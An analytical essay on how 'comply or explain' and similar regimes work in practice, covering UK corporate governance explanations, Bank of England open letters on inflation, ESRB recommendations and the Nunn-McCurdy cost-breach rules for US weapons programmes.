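The most detailed early study of the explanations covers the Combined Code, which replaced Cadbury's in 1998. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, followed 245 non-financial companies from the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies listed in London, from December 1998 to June 2004. They checked 1,286 annual reports against eight provisions on the separation of the chairman and chief executive roles, the senior independent director (a board member to whom shareholders can take concerns), the number and independence of non-executive directors, the length of executives' contracts, and the three main board committees.

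Companies complied in 8,712 of 10,288 possible cases, or 84.7%. The rate rose every year, from 76.7% in the first year to 91.4% in the last. The share of companies that departed from at least one provision fell from more than 90% in 1998 to 44% in 2004.

The largest increases in compliance were for provisions new to the Combined Code. Cadbury's code had allowed executives' contracts to run for three years, while the Combined Code recommended notice periods of a year or less. The share of companies meeting that standard rose from 35% to 80%. Cadbury's code had no provision for a senior independent director, and compliance with the Combined Code's provision rose from 57% to 92%.

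Arcot and colleagues sorted the remaining departures into three groups: those with no explanation, those with a general explanation that identified no special circumstances, and those with a specific explanation that included something about the company a reader could verify. The engineering group BBA gave a specific explanation in 1998 for not naming a senior independent director. It pointed out that three non-executives had joined within the past year, and said "the Board should be given time to settle into its new composition". A year later Reuters, which had not named one either, gave a general explanation, writing that it "considers such an appointment to be unnecessary at present".

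Reuters explained its failure to comply with the code in a boilerplate sentence. BBA gave a temporary reason, so a shareholder could check the following year whether the board had settled and made the appointment.

About 17% of departures, or roughly 270 cases, had no explanation. This broke the letter of the code as well as its spirit, yet the proportion barely changed until the end of the period. Companies gave specific reasons for only a minority of departures from every provision, with just over 40% for the senior independent director, 14% for nomination committees and about 20% for most of the others. Overall, roughly two in ten departures had no explanation, six had an unconvincing one and two had a genuine one.

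Even this may overstate the quality of the companies' explanations. Where the researchers could check the facts, they found some that were wrong, and they did not assess whether specific reasons made business sense. The pharmaceutical company GlaxoSmithKline, for example, defended two-year notice periods for its executives as a way of protecting its intellectual property. That reason is specific and may well be true, but the notice periods also benefit executives who sit on the board, by making them expensive to dismiss.

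The quality of explanations improved from 2001, when technology shares had fallen and the collapse of Enron had drawn attention to governance. The improvement came mainly from companies that began complying with the code and so no longer had to explain a departure. Companies with poor explanations moved to compliance faster than those with good ones, which raised the average even though individual companies seldom improved their explanations.

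### What shareholders did with the reasons

Shareholders seem well suited to review explanations under a comply-or-explain code because they own the company, appoint its directors and lose money if it is badly run. If they read the explanations, they can be expected to accept good reasons for departing from the code and to press a company with a bad reason until it changes the reason or the practice.

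Arcot and colleagues found little sign that shareholders pressed companies for better reasons. Most companies that departed from a provision repeated the same explanation each year until they switched to full compliance. Under shareholder pressure, some would have moved from general explanations to specific ones before complying. Companies that stopped complying rarely had to justify themselves either. Most gave no reason, and apart from purely temporary reasons, such as covering for a chief executive who had resigned, only one company in the whole sample gave a reason that was specific and verifiable.

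Companies may have been explaining themselves to their largest shareholders in private, but a company with a reason good enough to persuade those shareholders could easily have printed it in the annual report.

Poor performance got shareholders' attention at the supermarket chain Morrison. The company departed from six of the eight provisions, had no non-executive directors, and wrote in 2004 that its directors were "mindful of the provisions" and regularly reviewed the situation. Shareholders apparently raised no objection while the business did well. After taking over Safeway in 2004, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, and three more soon followed. By July 2005 its shares had lagged the FTSE 100 by nearly 40%. Its first non-executive director joined in March of that year, and four others had joined by September. The explanation had been just as weak in the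 good years, when it would have been most useful for shareholders to act on it.

Investors might also have profited from reading the explanations. The researchers found that a portfolio of companies that fully complied or gave specific reasons for departing returned 5% a year more than a portfolio of companies that departed with general reasons or none. When they adjusted for company size and the ratio of book value to market value, the gap exceeded 12% a year and was statistically significant. Compliance alone made no significant difference, and companies that departed with specific reasons did about as well as those that complied.

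Arcot and colleagues concluded that poor explanations were a sign of poor governance and that investors had not noticed. The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is hard to believe. They did not control for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, and acknowledged that it probably mattered. They also chose companies that were in the FTSE 350 at the end of 2003. This leaves out companies that had failed or shrunk by then, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

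The finding about attention weakens the theory behind comply-or-explain more than the finding about returns does, and it does not depend on share prices. A company gains nothing from having a good reason if shareholders only count departures from the code, and loses nothing by having a bad one if they wait for profits to fall before reacting. The duty to explain then produces text but has little effect on companies' decisions, because reviewers who do not take in the reasons cannot reward or punish them.

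More recent evidence is mixed. ISS, which advises large investors on how to vote, states in *The FRC's Annual Review of UK Corporate Governance Reporting* that its UK recommendations often depend on how convincing a company's explanation is. If so, a good explanation can now win votes, but ISS is describing its own work.

### Complying to avoid explaining

Empty explanations are a more visible failure than box-ticking, in which a company follows a provision that does not suit it to avoid criticism for departing from it. In 2005 the chairman of the publisher Informa complained to the Financial Times that some shareholder organisations at best ignored explanations and at worst criticised companies for not ticking every box.

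Box-ticking is a form of brittleness that is almost impossible to measure. A company that complies with a code does not have to explain its choice, so nobody learns whether a different arrangement would have served it better. Rising compliance could mean that boards are improving or that they have stopped arguing for alternatives.

In *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, Shrives and Brennan (2015) found that the number of FTSE 350 companies departing from the UK corporate governance code fell from 204 in 2004/5 to 125 in 2011/12, while the number of individual departures fell from 537 to 253. They argued that companies were heading in the wrong direction, because a code that accepts that no single set of rules suits every company should value a good explanation above compliance.

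Two theories of organisations have been used to explain the trend. Under institutional theory, organisations survive by conforming, so a board that is unsure how others will react will copy the practice, or even the wording, of respected companies. Under resource dependency theory, a company may instead value a director's banking or legal connections more than the independence the code recommends, and so depart from it. Both theories predict weak explanations, since a board that conforms out of caution has nothing to explain, and one that departs for convenience may prefer not to draw attention to it.

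The FRC now shares much of this view. In March 2026, its *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* said that some stakeholders had turned the code into a compliance exercise and that companies felt unable to depart from its provisions. Worse, it reported that several companies had claimed full compliance when they had clearly departed from at least one provision without disclosing or explaining the departure.

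According to the FRC, the code was never meant to make investors treat a departure as a fault to correct. The original Cadbury report is more ambiguous. The committee told companies to apply the code in the light of their own circumstances, but it also wanted shareholder pressure to "hasten its widespread adoption", and it told smaller companies that could not yet comply to aim for full compliance. Investors who treated departures as faults were therefore following part of the committee's advice.

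### What a good explanation contains

Shrives and Brennan judged 646 explanations on seven characteristics, some of them adapted from the standards that accountants use for financial information.

| Test | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Location | Can readers find the explanation easily, or is it scattered through the annual report? |
| Comprehensiveness | Does it name the provision and give a reason tailored to the company? |
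| Originality | Did the company write it or copy it from someone else? |
| Length | How much does the company write? |
| Complexity | How hard is the text to follow? |
| Specificity | Does it refer to the company's own circumstances? |
| Attestation | Does anyone outside the company, such as the auditor, vouch for it? |

To test originality, they used Turnitin, the software universities use to catch plagiarism, to check the explanations from companies that had let one person serve as both chairman and chief executive. Overall, the explanations most needed improvement in location, complexity and specificity. The auditors' apparent silence also raised questions. In both periods, there were about 18% fewer explanations than departures. This is close to the 17% of departures for which Arcot and colleagues found no reason given, although one explanation can cover several departures.

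Most of these tests concern presentation, and a well-placed, original and readable explanation can still contain a bad reason. The FRC's own checklist covers more of the substance. Under it, a company should set out the background, give a convincing rationale for what it does instead, consider the risks and how it is reducing them, and say whether and when it intends to comply. The whole explanation should be understandable and persuasive.

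The FRC's example of a good explanation comes from the engineering company Rolls-Royce. Under the code, the head of a pay committee should have served on such a committee for at least twelve months. When the previous head left at the end of 2019, Rolls-Royce replaced her with Irene Dorner, who had joined the committee only five months earlier. The company gave the dates and explained that Dorner had attended six of the committee's meetings and had once run human resources for a workforce of 55,000. Shareholders could weigh that experience against the seven-month shortfall. By contrast, another company wrote that the independence of its chair "was fully explained and justified at the time of appointment", which gives shareholders no reasons to assess.

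Even a detailed explanation can disguise delay. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) criticised a company for saying little about why it had reviewed its board's performance internally, when the code recommends an external review at least every three years. The FRC's more robust example came from a board whose external review had been due in 2021. Each year that board had decided that an external review would be of limited benefit because so many directors had changed. The board described its internal reviews for 2022, 2023 and 2024 and said it would choose a method for 2025 in due course.

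This explanation is specific and easy to check, but it would let the company postpone the external review for as long as directors kept changing. The most useful item on the FRC's list is therefore probably the date by which the company intends to comply. A board that misses its own deadline has to give a new reason for not complying, and shareholders can notice the change without knowing much about the business.

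### Raising standards without a statute

The main defence of the system is that standards rose a long way with very little law. *A Review of Compliance with Cadbury* (Conyon and Mallin, 1997) found very high compliance with the original code. Cadbury himself partly credited the listing rule.

The figures on executives' contracts are better evidence for comply or explain than the figures on overall compliance. When the Combined Code came in, only 35% of the companies in the sample met its standard of one year's notice. A statute with the same standard would have immediately put the other 65% in breach of the law, so legislators would probably have chosen a weaker standard or a long transition. Under comply or explain, the code could set a standard that most companies didn't yet meet, and most of those companies met it within six years.

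Nobody can say how much of this the code caused, because the studies have no comparison group of similar companies without a code, and the same years brought the Enron scandal, more public interest in boardroom pay and the possibility of legislation. Still, compliance changed most on the provisions that called for the most change, as would be expected if the code were effective. Compliance with the audit committee provision, which differed little from Cadbury's, hardly changed.

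The default may have contributed more to this success than the explanations did. Companies moved towards the published standard even though few people seem to have read the explanations from those that departed from it. Having to announce departures every year to an audience that counted them was apparently enough. The Basel guide lacked this advantage because nobody kept a list of the authorities that departed from it.

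If explanations matter so little, some provisions might as well be compulsory. Arcot and colleagues proposed a simple way to identify them:

value of flexibility = departures with a specific reason ÷ departures with no reason

A high ratio suggests companies use their freedom for good purposes. The ratio was below one for three provisions: the minimum share of non-executive directors, the requirement that most of those directors be independent, and the make-up of the pay committee. Compliance with the first two was already at 98% and 95%, so the researchers thought little would be lost by making those two law. Flexibility looked most valuable for the provisions on the senior independent director and the audit committee.

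The ratio of specific reasons to missing ones is too generous because it leaves out general, boilerplate reasons, the largest group. Roughly two departures in ten come with a specific reason, six with a general one and two with none, so the ratio is one. Counting general reasons as misuse would reduce it to a quarter. However, a company that gives no reason may still have a good one. The ratio also leaves out the benefit to companies that comply now but may need to depart later, for instance when a director resigns without notice, though a law with a grace period could deal with most such cases.

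The ratio suggests a sensible order for introducing a demanding standard. A regulator could begin with comply or explain, see which departures come with good reasons, and make the provision compulsory once almost every company complies and the rest offer no useful explanation. Arcot and colleagues noted that the UK instead tightened the provisions on non-executives but kept them voluntary.

### The 2024 Code

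The latest version of the code applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2025. Under its new Principle C, boards should report on their decisions and the outcomes, and clearly explain any departure from the code, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2024). The FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) also introduced Provision 29, under which boards declare whether their most important internal controls are effective. This provision took effect a year after the rest of the code.

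The new code also places more demands on reviewers. A comparison of the two texts by another law firm, White & Case (2024), states that investors and their advisers "must consider explanations for departures from the Code thoughtfully". Under the version that took effect in November 2004, institutional shareholders were already expected to consider explanations carefully, avoid box-ticking and reply in writing if they disagreed. However, the listing rule binds only companies, so an investor who ignores every explanation does not break it.

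Each year the FRC examines the annual reports of 100 randomly chosen companies. The number that disclosed a departure from at least one provision fell sharply but has since risen.

| FRC review | Companies disclosing a departure, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 73 |
| 2023 | 63 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 25 |
| 2026 | 39 |

Part of the fall probably came from a single provision, which asked companies to align executives' pension contributions with those of the rest of the workforce. Many companies had long explained departures from it, but only three in the 2025 sample still needed to. As with executives' contracts, departures were common at first and became rare once companies had adjusted.

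The rise is harder to interpret. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), the first to cover the 2024 Code, presents it as companies making active use of their freedom. But with samples of 100, a difference of 14 companies is only just larger than chance would commonly produce. Some companies may also have started to admit departures they would previously have hidden, which would make their reporting more honest without changing their governance. The FRC's guidance of March 2026 can explain little of the rise, because it appeared after most of the financial years covered had ended. The most common departures concerned the independence of the chair, how long the chair had served, and annual reviews of the board's performance. Smaller companies departed slightly more often than others.

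Mark Babington, the FRC's executive director of regulatory standards, argued that the number of departures matters less than whether investors get a clear and convincing explanation. Progress on that measure has been slow. FM magazine's *UK FRC* reported that the FRC's 2023 review found unexplained departures and boilerplate. In 2026 the FRC praised companies that set out their reasons, the risks and whether the arrangement was temporary, but it still found that the quality of explanations was inconsistent and needed to improve.

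## Central bank letters and "act or explain" recommendations

Shareholders who dislike a company's reasons can vote against its directors or sell their shares. Public authorities usually explain themselves to another public body, which may have little power over them or little wish to use it. The Bank of England must write to the government whenever inflation is well off target, but nobody formally judges the letter. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) judges the reasons that governments and regulators give for not following its recommendations, but it can do little if those reasons are bad.

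### The rule for open letters

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) sets interest rates, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK's finance minister, sets the inflation target in a document called the remit. The target is 2% a year on the Consumer Prices Index (CPI). According to Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC* (2026), the October 2026 remit keeps the rule that the Governor writes an open letter if inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target. The rule therefore requires a letter at 3.1% inflation but not at 3.0%.

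The Governor publishes the letter with the minutes of the next MPC meeting. If the inflation figure comes out after that meeting has begun but before the minutes appear, the letter is due within seven days. If inflation is still more than one percentage point off target three months later, the Governor writes again.

HM Treasury's *HMT open letters* lists what each letter should set out:

- why inflation has moved away from the target, and the outlook for it
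- what the committee is doing in response
- the horizon over which the committee thinks it appropriate to return inflation to the target
- the trade-off it has made between stable inflation and stable output
- how all this meets the government's objectives for monetary policy

The letter covers the horizon and the trade-off because the committee is not supposed to hit the target regardless of the harm to the economy. The Bank of England's *Inflation targeting in practice* quotes the June 1998 remit, which said that trying to hold inflation at the target after a shock could cause "undesirable volatility in output". If oil prices jump, higher interest rates reduce spending at home but do little to make oil cheaper. The committee may therefore miss the target for a while if the Governor explains why. An early defence of the system in The Independent called this "constrained discretion".

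### From no letters to one a quarter

The economist Charlie Bean, who later joined the Bank, estimated in 1998 that inflation would be more than a percentage point from the target perhaps 40% to 60% of the time. But the first letter took ten years to arrive, as the Bank told MPs in evidence reported in Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026).

Mervyn King, then Governor of the Bank of England, wrote a letter to the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, after CPI inflation reached 3.1% in March 2007. The Bank's press notice, *Letter from the Governor to the Chancellor* (2007), announced it on 17 April. The letter itself drew press coverage, and the Birmingham Post reported that both men tried to play it down. They had some reason to, because the older Retail Prices Index had risen by 4.8%, the most since July 1991.

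Letters soon became common. The Bank of England's correspondence list and the Treasury's records show at least 41, and probably 43, by September 2026. Most came in three long runs.

| Period | Consecutive letters | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2010 to February 2012 | 9 | Above target |
| February 2015 to December 2016 | 8 | Below target |
| September 2021 to March 2024 | Probably 11 | Above target |

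From April 2007 to September 2026, governors wrote letters in slightly more than half of the quarters. Bean's estimate was about right, but only for the system's second and third decades.

### Letters from 2007, 2010 and 2026

According to the extract in *Central Banker to Treasurer with love* (2007), a blog post, King began the first letter with the inflation figure and the rule that obliged him to write, then went over the committee's legal objectives. A news report archived by News Sniffer lists a recent rise in oil prices among his reasons. He also promised to disregard short-term movements in inflation, so readers had reason not to expect a sharp response to one bad month.

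The remit used to require a forecast of when inflation would return to target. The Bank of England (2010) letter of 17 May, written when inflation was 3.7%, lists among the required contents "the period within which we expect inflation to return to the target". Anyone could check such a forecast later. The remit now requires the horizon that the committee judges appropriate, which is a statement of intent and harder to prove wrong.

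The four-page letter of 30 April 2026 from Bailey (2026), King's successor but one, explains the causes of inflation in detail. Inflation had risen to 3.3% in March. War in the Middle East had restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and a litre of petrol had risen from 130 pence in February to about 157 pence in April. Bailey traced the effects through household energy bills, fertiliser and food. The Bank forecast inflation of 3.1% in the second quarter and 3.3% in the third, with a further rise in the fourth. Bailey admitted that the third-quarter figure was 1.4 percentage points higher than the Bank had expected in February.

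Bailey was much vaguer about the response. The committee had left interest rates at 3.75%, would monitor the situation and stood "ready to act as necessary". He said inflation would return to target "in the medium term", but gave no date or number of years. He listed the factors the committee considers when choosing a horizon, such as the persistence of the shock and how quickly interest rates affect the economy, but did not say what horizon it had chosen. He also did not say how much output or employment the committee hoped to protect by tolerating the overshoot.

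The letter therefore gave only boilerplate on two of the five required items, though it was otherwise specific. The committee had a fair excuse, because the path of inflation depended on a war and it had not committed to any of its three energy price scenarios. But it could have given a rough date for inflation's return to target under each one.

Bailey's own figures also raise a question about his main reason. Energy prices directly contributed 0.3 points to an inflation rate that was 1.3 points above target. Inflation was already 3.0% in February, and services prices were rising by 4.5% a year. The committee had expected inflation to fall to around 2% from April. The war upset that forecast, but it does not explain why inflation was still a full point above target when the war began. A demanding reviewer would have pressed him on this. Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, replied the same day,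 thanking him for the letter and acknowledging the new projection, as HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026) shows.

### Signs of routine

The wording has become standard. The letters of September 2025 (Bailey, 2025), December 2025 (Bailey, 2025) and April 2026 all open with the latest inflation figure, followed by an almost identical paragraph about what the remit requires. This is only weak evidence that the exercise has become empty, since any official who writes the same kind of letter every few months will reuse the opening, and the analysis that follows changes with events.

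Chancellors replied to the Governor's letters on the same day in March 2024, June 2025, December 2025, April 2026 and September 2026. This means they had either seen the letters in advance or spent little time considering them. The replies are courteous. In HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2010), George Osborne, the new Chancellor, wrote that he was "grateful for your explanation" and went through the temporary factors behind the rise in inflation, including higher VAT and fuel prices.

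The Chancellor is an odd choice to review the Governor's letters. The Bank became independent so that politicians could not hold interest rates down for their own benefit. A Chancellor who complained that the Bank had done too little about inflation would be asking for higher mortgage rates, and one who complained that it had done too much would seem to be interfering. Thanking the Governor avoids both problems. The Chancellor has indirect power through the remit and the appointment of four of the committee's nine members, but no procedure ties either to the quality of a letter.

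MPs are better placed to press for answers because the House of Commons Treasury Committee can question the Governor in person. Bailey copied the April 2026 letter to the committee's chair. In March 2009 a letter was due on the morning of such a hearing, and the Bank of England (2009) published it an hour early so that King could refer to it there.

That letter, like others of the time, came out on the same day as the inflation figure. The Treasury now prefers the letter to accompany the minutes of the next meeting, so that the committee has time to settle its strategy and explain the trade-offs. This makes sense, but the letter can be out of date when it is published. The letters exchanged in December 2025 concerned October's inflation rate of 3.6%. HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2025) acknowledged that the rate for November was already down to 3.2% by the time they appeared.

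### Effects on interest rates and expectations

The duty to write has not pushed interest rates in any consistent direction. Inflation was too high during the run of nine letters from 2010 to 2012, yet the Bank kept its main rate at 0.5% and loosened policy further by expanding its purchases of government bonds in October 2011 and February 2012. The economy was weak and the committee expected inflation to fall, so this was defensible, but a presumption to act on high inflation would have implied the opposite. During the run that began in 2021, the Bank raised the rate to 5.25% by August 2023. The rule was the same in both periods, and the obvious difference was inflation, which stood at 10.7% in November 2022, according to Metals Mine's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (2022).

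The letters' effect on public inflation expectations is harder to judge. The Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026), which launched an inquiry in September 2026, notes that inflation has averaged 2.5% since independence, compared with 7.3% in the thirty years before. But independence, a public target and published minutes came in at the same time as the letters, and the best decade for inflation was the one in which no Governor had to write a letter. The Bank told the same inquiry that open letters are relatively uncommon internationally, so they are unlikely to be essential to low inflation.

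Studying market reactions would not settle the question either. Under the old timetable, the inflation figure normally came out at 9:30 and the letter at 10:30, so traders had an hour to absorb the figure before they saw the letter. Now the letter is published alongside the committee's interest rate decision and often new forecasts, and bond prices could move in response to any of them.

If the duty to write a letter changes policy at all, it probably does so before a letter is due. Interest rates take a year or more to have their full effect on prices, so by the time a Governor has to write, it is too late to make the decisions that might have prevented the overshoot. A committee that wanted to avoid the letter might act earlier. That motive was presumably strongest before 2007, when no Governor had yet written one, and is weaker now that letters are routine. It is impossible to tell from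 the record how strong the motive was, because inflation was also calm in those years for other reasons.

### How the ESRB judges inaction

Under Regulation 1092/2010, the EU law that created the ESRB, the ESRB's General Board can issue a recommendation when it identifies a significant risk to the financial system. Adopting one requires two-thirds of the votes cast. The Board can address the recommendation to a government, a national supervisor or an EU body, and must include a timetable.

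Under Article 17, the addressee must then report what it has done or justify its inaction. If it acted, assessors grade it as fully, largely or partially compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. If it did not act, they grade its explanation as sufficient or insufficient, and a sufficient explanation counts as compliance.

If the Board decides that an addressee neither followed the recommendation nor justified its inaction, it informs the addressee and other EU institutions, including the Council, where the member states' governments meet. If the recommendation was public, the European Parliament may also invite the ESRB's chair to present the decision, and the addressee may ask to take part in the discussion. The procedure ends there. The ESRB cannot impose fines, and its recommendations are not legally binding.

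The early recommendation ESRB/2011/3 shows how much delay this allows. In December 2011 the ESRB asked every member state to name in law an authority responsible for the stability of the whole financial system, to give the central bank a leading role in it, and to protect the authority's independence. Without such an authority, later warnings about credit or house prices might have no obvious recipient. Governments had until mid-2013 to report back, and the ESRB published its assessment of their responses in 2014.

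Most countries set up an authority within a few years. Spain did not create its committee until 2019, and Italy did not legislate for one until December 2023, a decade after the deadline. Both countries' central banks could already set capital buffers under EU banking law, which narrowed the gap. But the ESRB could only record and report the delay. It could not appoint an authority itself or sue a government for failing to do so.

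The choice of reviewer may also soften the verdicts. The governors of the national central banks hold most of the votes on the General Board. They understand the subject far better than most shareholders understand a company's board, and they have a stake in the outcome because a banking crisis in one country can spread to the rest. But each governor knows that the Board may soon judge their own country's response. The Board also decides case by case whether to publish a recommendation, and a bad grade that only officials see is unlikely to embarrass a government.

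### A sharp trigger and a formal verdict

| Part | Open letters | ESRB recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | CPI inflation | None fixed in advance |
| Threshold | More than one point from 2% | A two-thirds vote of the General Board |
| Default | None, only a duty to write | The recommended action |
| Addressee | The Governor | A government, supervisor or EU body |
| Deadline | The minutes of the next meeting, then every three months | Set in each recommendation |
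| Reviewer | The Chancellor, with no formal verdict | The General Board, which issues grades |
| Consequence of rejection | None | A report to other EU institutions |

The numerical trigger protects the Bank's duty from inaction bias, since the Governor has to write a letter when inflation is at 3.1%, even if everyone involved would prefer to wait. The ESRB's first step has no such protection. Central bankers must agree that a risk is serious enough to justify criticising a member state, and if they hesitate, no government has to explain anything.

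The ESRB's advantage comes after addressees give their reasons, because its assessors must decide whether each addressee did what the recommendation asked and grade its response. If anyone had assessed the Bank of England this way in April 2026, they would have had to decide whether "the medium term" counts as a horizon.

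## Cost overruns in US weapons programmes

Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, when the unit cost of a major US weapons programme grows past a set threshold, the Secretary of Defense must terminate the programme unless the Secretary certifies to Congress that it should continue. Staying silent therefore has a much harsher consequence than it does for the Bank of England or the addressee of an ESRB recommendation. The Act creates a rebuttable presumption of termination that binds a government department. The department has usually rebutted it, including in 2024 for the Sentinel nuclear missile.

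### How a programme breaches the threshold

The Nunn-McCurdy Act began as a one-year provision by Senator Nunn, according to Sullivan's *DOD Cost Overruns* (2011), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Representative McCurdy proposed the permanent version a year later, and Congress enacted it in 1982. The Act covers only the largest programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) puts the cut-off at about $3.1 billion for procurement or $525 million for research and development, in 2020 dollars.

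The law uses two indicators:

- programme acquisition unit cost = total cost of development, procurement and related construction and operations ÷ number of units
- procurement unit cost = total cost of procurement ÷ number of units

Either one can cause a breach. The thresholds apply to growth in constant dollars, so general inflation does not count. FedLexGraph's *Cost Growth—Unit Cost Reports (Nunn-McCurdy)* reproduces the thresholds from the US Code.

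| Breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more |
| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more |

The original baseline is the cost estimate made before the programme entered development, and the current baseline is the latest approved revision of that estimate. A programme needs to cross the threshold for only one of the two baselines.

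The service buying the weapon decides whether a breach has occurred. Under PolicyRisk's *§4374 Unit Cost Reports*, the programme manager sends a cost report to the service's acquisition executive, who checks the figures against the thresholds. If the head of the service agrees that there is a breach, Congress must be notified within 45 days of the end of the quarter, or within 45 days of the manager's report if the manager reported the breach mid-quarter. A significant breach requires only a report, while a critical one triggers the presumption.

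### What the Secretary must certify

After a critical breach, the Secretary has to find the root cause of the cost growth. With the Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, who runs the department's cost analysis office, the Secretary also estimates what it would cost to finish the programme as planned, to finish it with reduced requirements, or to buy something else. The programme then ends unless the Secretary sends Congress a written certification within 60 days of the due date of the next Selected Acquisition Report, the standard report on a programme's cost and schedule. PolicyRisk's *§4376 Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold* gives the five findings that it must contain:

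- continuing the programme is essential to national security
- no alternative would provide acceptable capability at less cost
- the Director has determined that the new cost estimates are reasonable
- the programme is a higher priority than the programmes that will lose money to pay for it
- its management structure is adequate to control costs

The Secretary must submit the certification with the root cause analysis and the basis for each finding. According to GovInfo's *Breach of significant cost growth threshold or critical cost growth threshold*, if the certification is late, the department may not commit funds to the programme's major contracts until Congress has had the certification and the cost report for 30 days of continuous session.

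After certifying a programme, the Secretary must restructure it to address the root cause of the overrun and rescind its most recent milestone approval, the formal permission to enter a phase such as development or production. With limited exceptions, the programme then needs a new approval before it can sign or extend contracts. The Secretary must also report which other programmes lost funding.

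However, the certification doesn't need approval from anyone outside the department. Congress receives the certification and can cut the programme's budget, but it could do that without Nunn-McCurdy.

### The reforms of 2009 and 2025

The certification requirement existed before the duty to terminate an uncertified programme. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) explains that the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 introduced that duty. The Act also introduced the root cause analysis and the loss of milestone approval.

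By 2011 the department wanted relief from some of these requirements when a breach came mainly from buying fewer units. It pointed to Excalibur, a guided artillery shell. The Army had cut its order from 30,000 to 6,264 after deciding it needed fewer. Spreading the fixed cost of development over so many fewer shells raises the development cost per shell almost fivefold, even if nobody overspends. The law now allows exemptions in such cases from the loss of milestone approval and the regular reviews that follow, but the Secretary still has to certify the programme.

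Excalibur's quantity cut set off the kind of false alarm that makes an automatic trigger unreliable, and a rebuttable presumption handles such cases well. But Sullivan notes that the department often cuts quantities because a programme has become too expensive, and the higher unit cost is then a result of the original problem.

Congress made smaller changes in December 2025. The defence authorisation act for 2026 kept the thresholds, the deadline and the presumption, but changed the second finding. An alternative used to count only if it could meet the "joint military requirement", but now it has to provide "acceptable capability". This could make certification harder, because a cheaper weapon that falls short of the formal requirement might still be acceptable. However, the Secretary decides what is acceptable, and under the act no longer has to consult the Joint Requirements Oversight Council,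 a panel of senior officers that reviews what new weapons need to do.

An act of December 2024 also extended the critical breach procedure to highly classified programmes, which had been exempt, according to a note that GovInfo prints alongside the code.

### Breaches and terminations since 1997

GAO counted 74 breaches between 1997 and 2009, 39 of them critical and 35 significant. They occurred in 47 of the department's 134 major programmes, and eighteen programmes breached more than once. The Space Based Infrared System High, a missile-warning satellite system, breached four times, and the F-35 fighter three times.

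The department clearly refused to recertify only two programmes, the Navy Area Theater Ballistic Missile Defense and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, or about one for every twenty critical breaches. Five other programmes that had breached, including the Comanche helicopter and a new presidential helicopter, also ended, but GAO could not tell whether the breach was the reason. Counting all seven, about 15% of the programmes that breached were terminated.

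These figures mostly describe the law before 2009, when there was no duty to terminate, although people often use them to judge the presumption. There is less evidence from later years. The Congressional Research Service reports 24 breaches in the ten years from 2012, half of them critical. The department cancelled at least one programme under the new rules, the JTRS Ground Mobile Radio (a family of radios for Army vehicles), after a Nunn-McCurdy review in 2011.

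Most breaches had several causes. Engineering and design problems contributed to 50 of the 74, schedule problems to 44, changes in quantity to 41 and revised estimates to 38. Production problems contributed to only 16. GAO concluded that many programmes had started without knowing enough about what they required or what it would cost. For example, the Army assumed that its WIN-T communications network could use commercial radios. It could not, and the original estimate of development costs was at least $1.3 billion too low.

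If the original estimate was unrealistic, the breach mainly reveals a mistake the department made years earlier. Nearly 40% of breaches came after the decision to start production, when few options for restructuring were left. From 2012 to 2021, the share was more than half.

### The Sentinel breach

Northrop Grumman is developing the Sentinel missile to replace the Minuteman III, the land-based part of the US nuclear arsenal. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* that more than 600 facilities across five states also need replacing.

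When Sentinel entered development in September 2020, the Pentagon expected it to cost $77.7 billion. The Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach in January 2024, and the Pentagon's review produced a much higher estimate six months later.

| Date | Cost per missile | Growth since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | About $118 million | – |
| January 2024 | About $162 million | 37% |
| July 2024 | About $214 million | 81% |

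The January figure was over the 25% limit for the current baseline but under the 50% limit for the original one. The July figure was far above both and implied a total cost of $140.9 billion. Most of the growth came from the launch facilities and their conversion, and comparatively little came from the missile.

On 8 July 2024 William LaPlante, the department's head of acquisition, certified that Sentinel met all five conditions. He also withdrew its development approval and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme, which he expected to delay it by several years. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, called the certification "a box-checking exercise with no real accountability".

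The restructuring has not solved the programme's problems. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) notes that GAO still found "Critical Risks" in September 2025. In February 2026, Scanlon reported that GAO had also warned about delays to Sentinel's software and the risks of keeping Minuteman in service longer.

### Why the department usually certifies

POGO objects in its fact sheet *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight* that the Secretary can reinstate a programme however large its overruns or delays. The Secretary leads the department that chose the weapon, told Congress it was necessary and would have to explain the wasted money if the programme were cancelled. Other regimes give the decision to an independent reviewer, but under the Nunn-McCurdy Act the Secretary can rebut the presumption of cancellation by signing a statement that it should not apply.

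The five findings do little to restrain a Secretary who wants to continue a programme. Almost any major weapon can be described as essential to national security, and the department sets its own priorities. The Director's assessment of the cost estimates is the most independent of the findings, but the Director works for the Secretary. The assessment also covers only whether the new price is realistic, not whether the weapon is worth it.

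The conflict of interest is only partial. An Air Force general may want Sentinel at almost any price, but the Secretary has to pay for it from a budget that also funds ships and tanks. The fourth finding makes this trade-off explicit, and the Secretary must later report which programmes lost funding. This gives the rest of the department a reason to object, though mostly in private.

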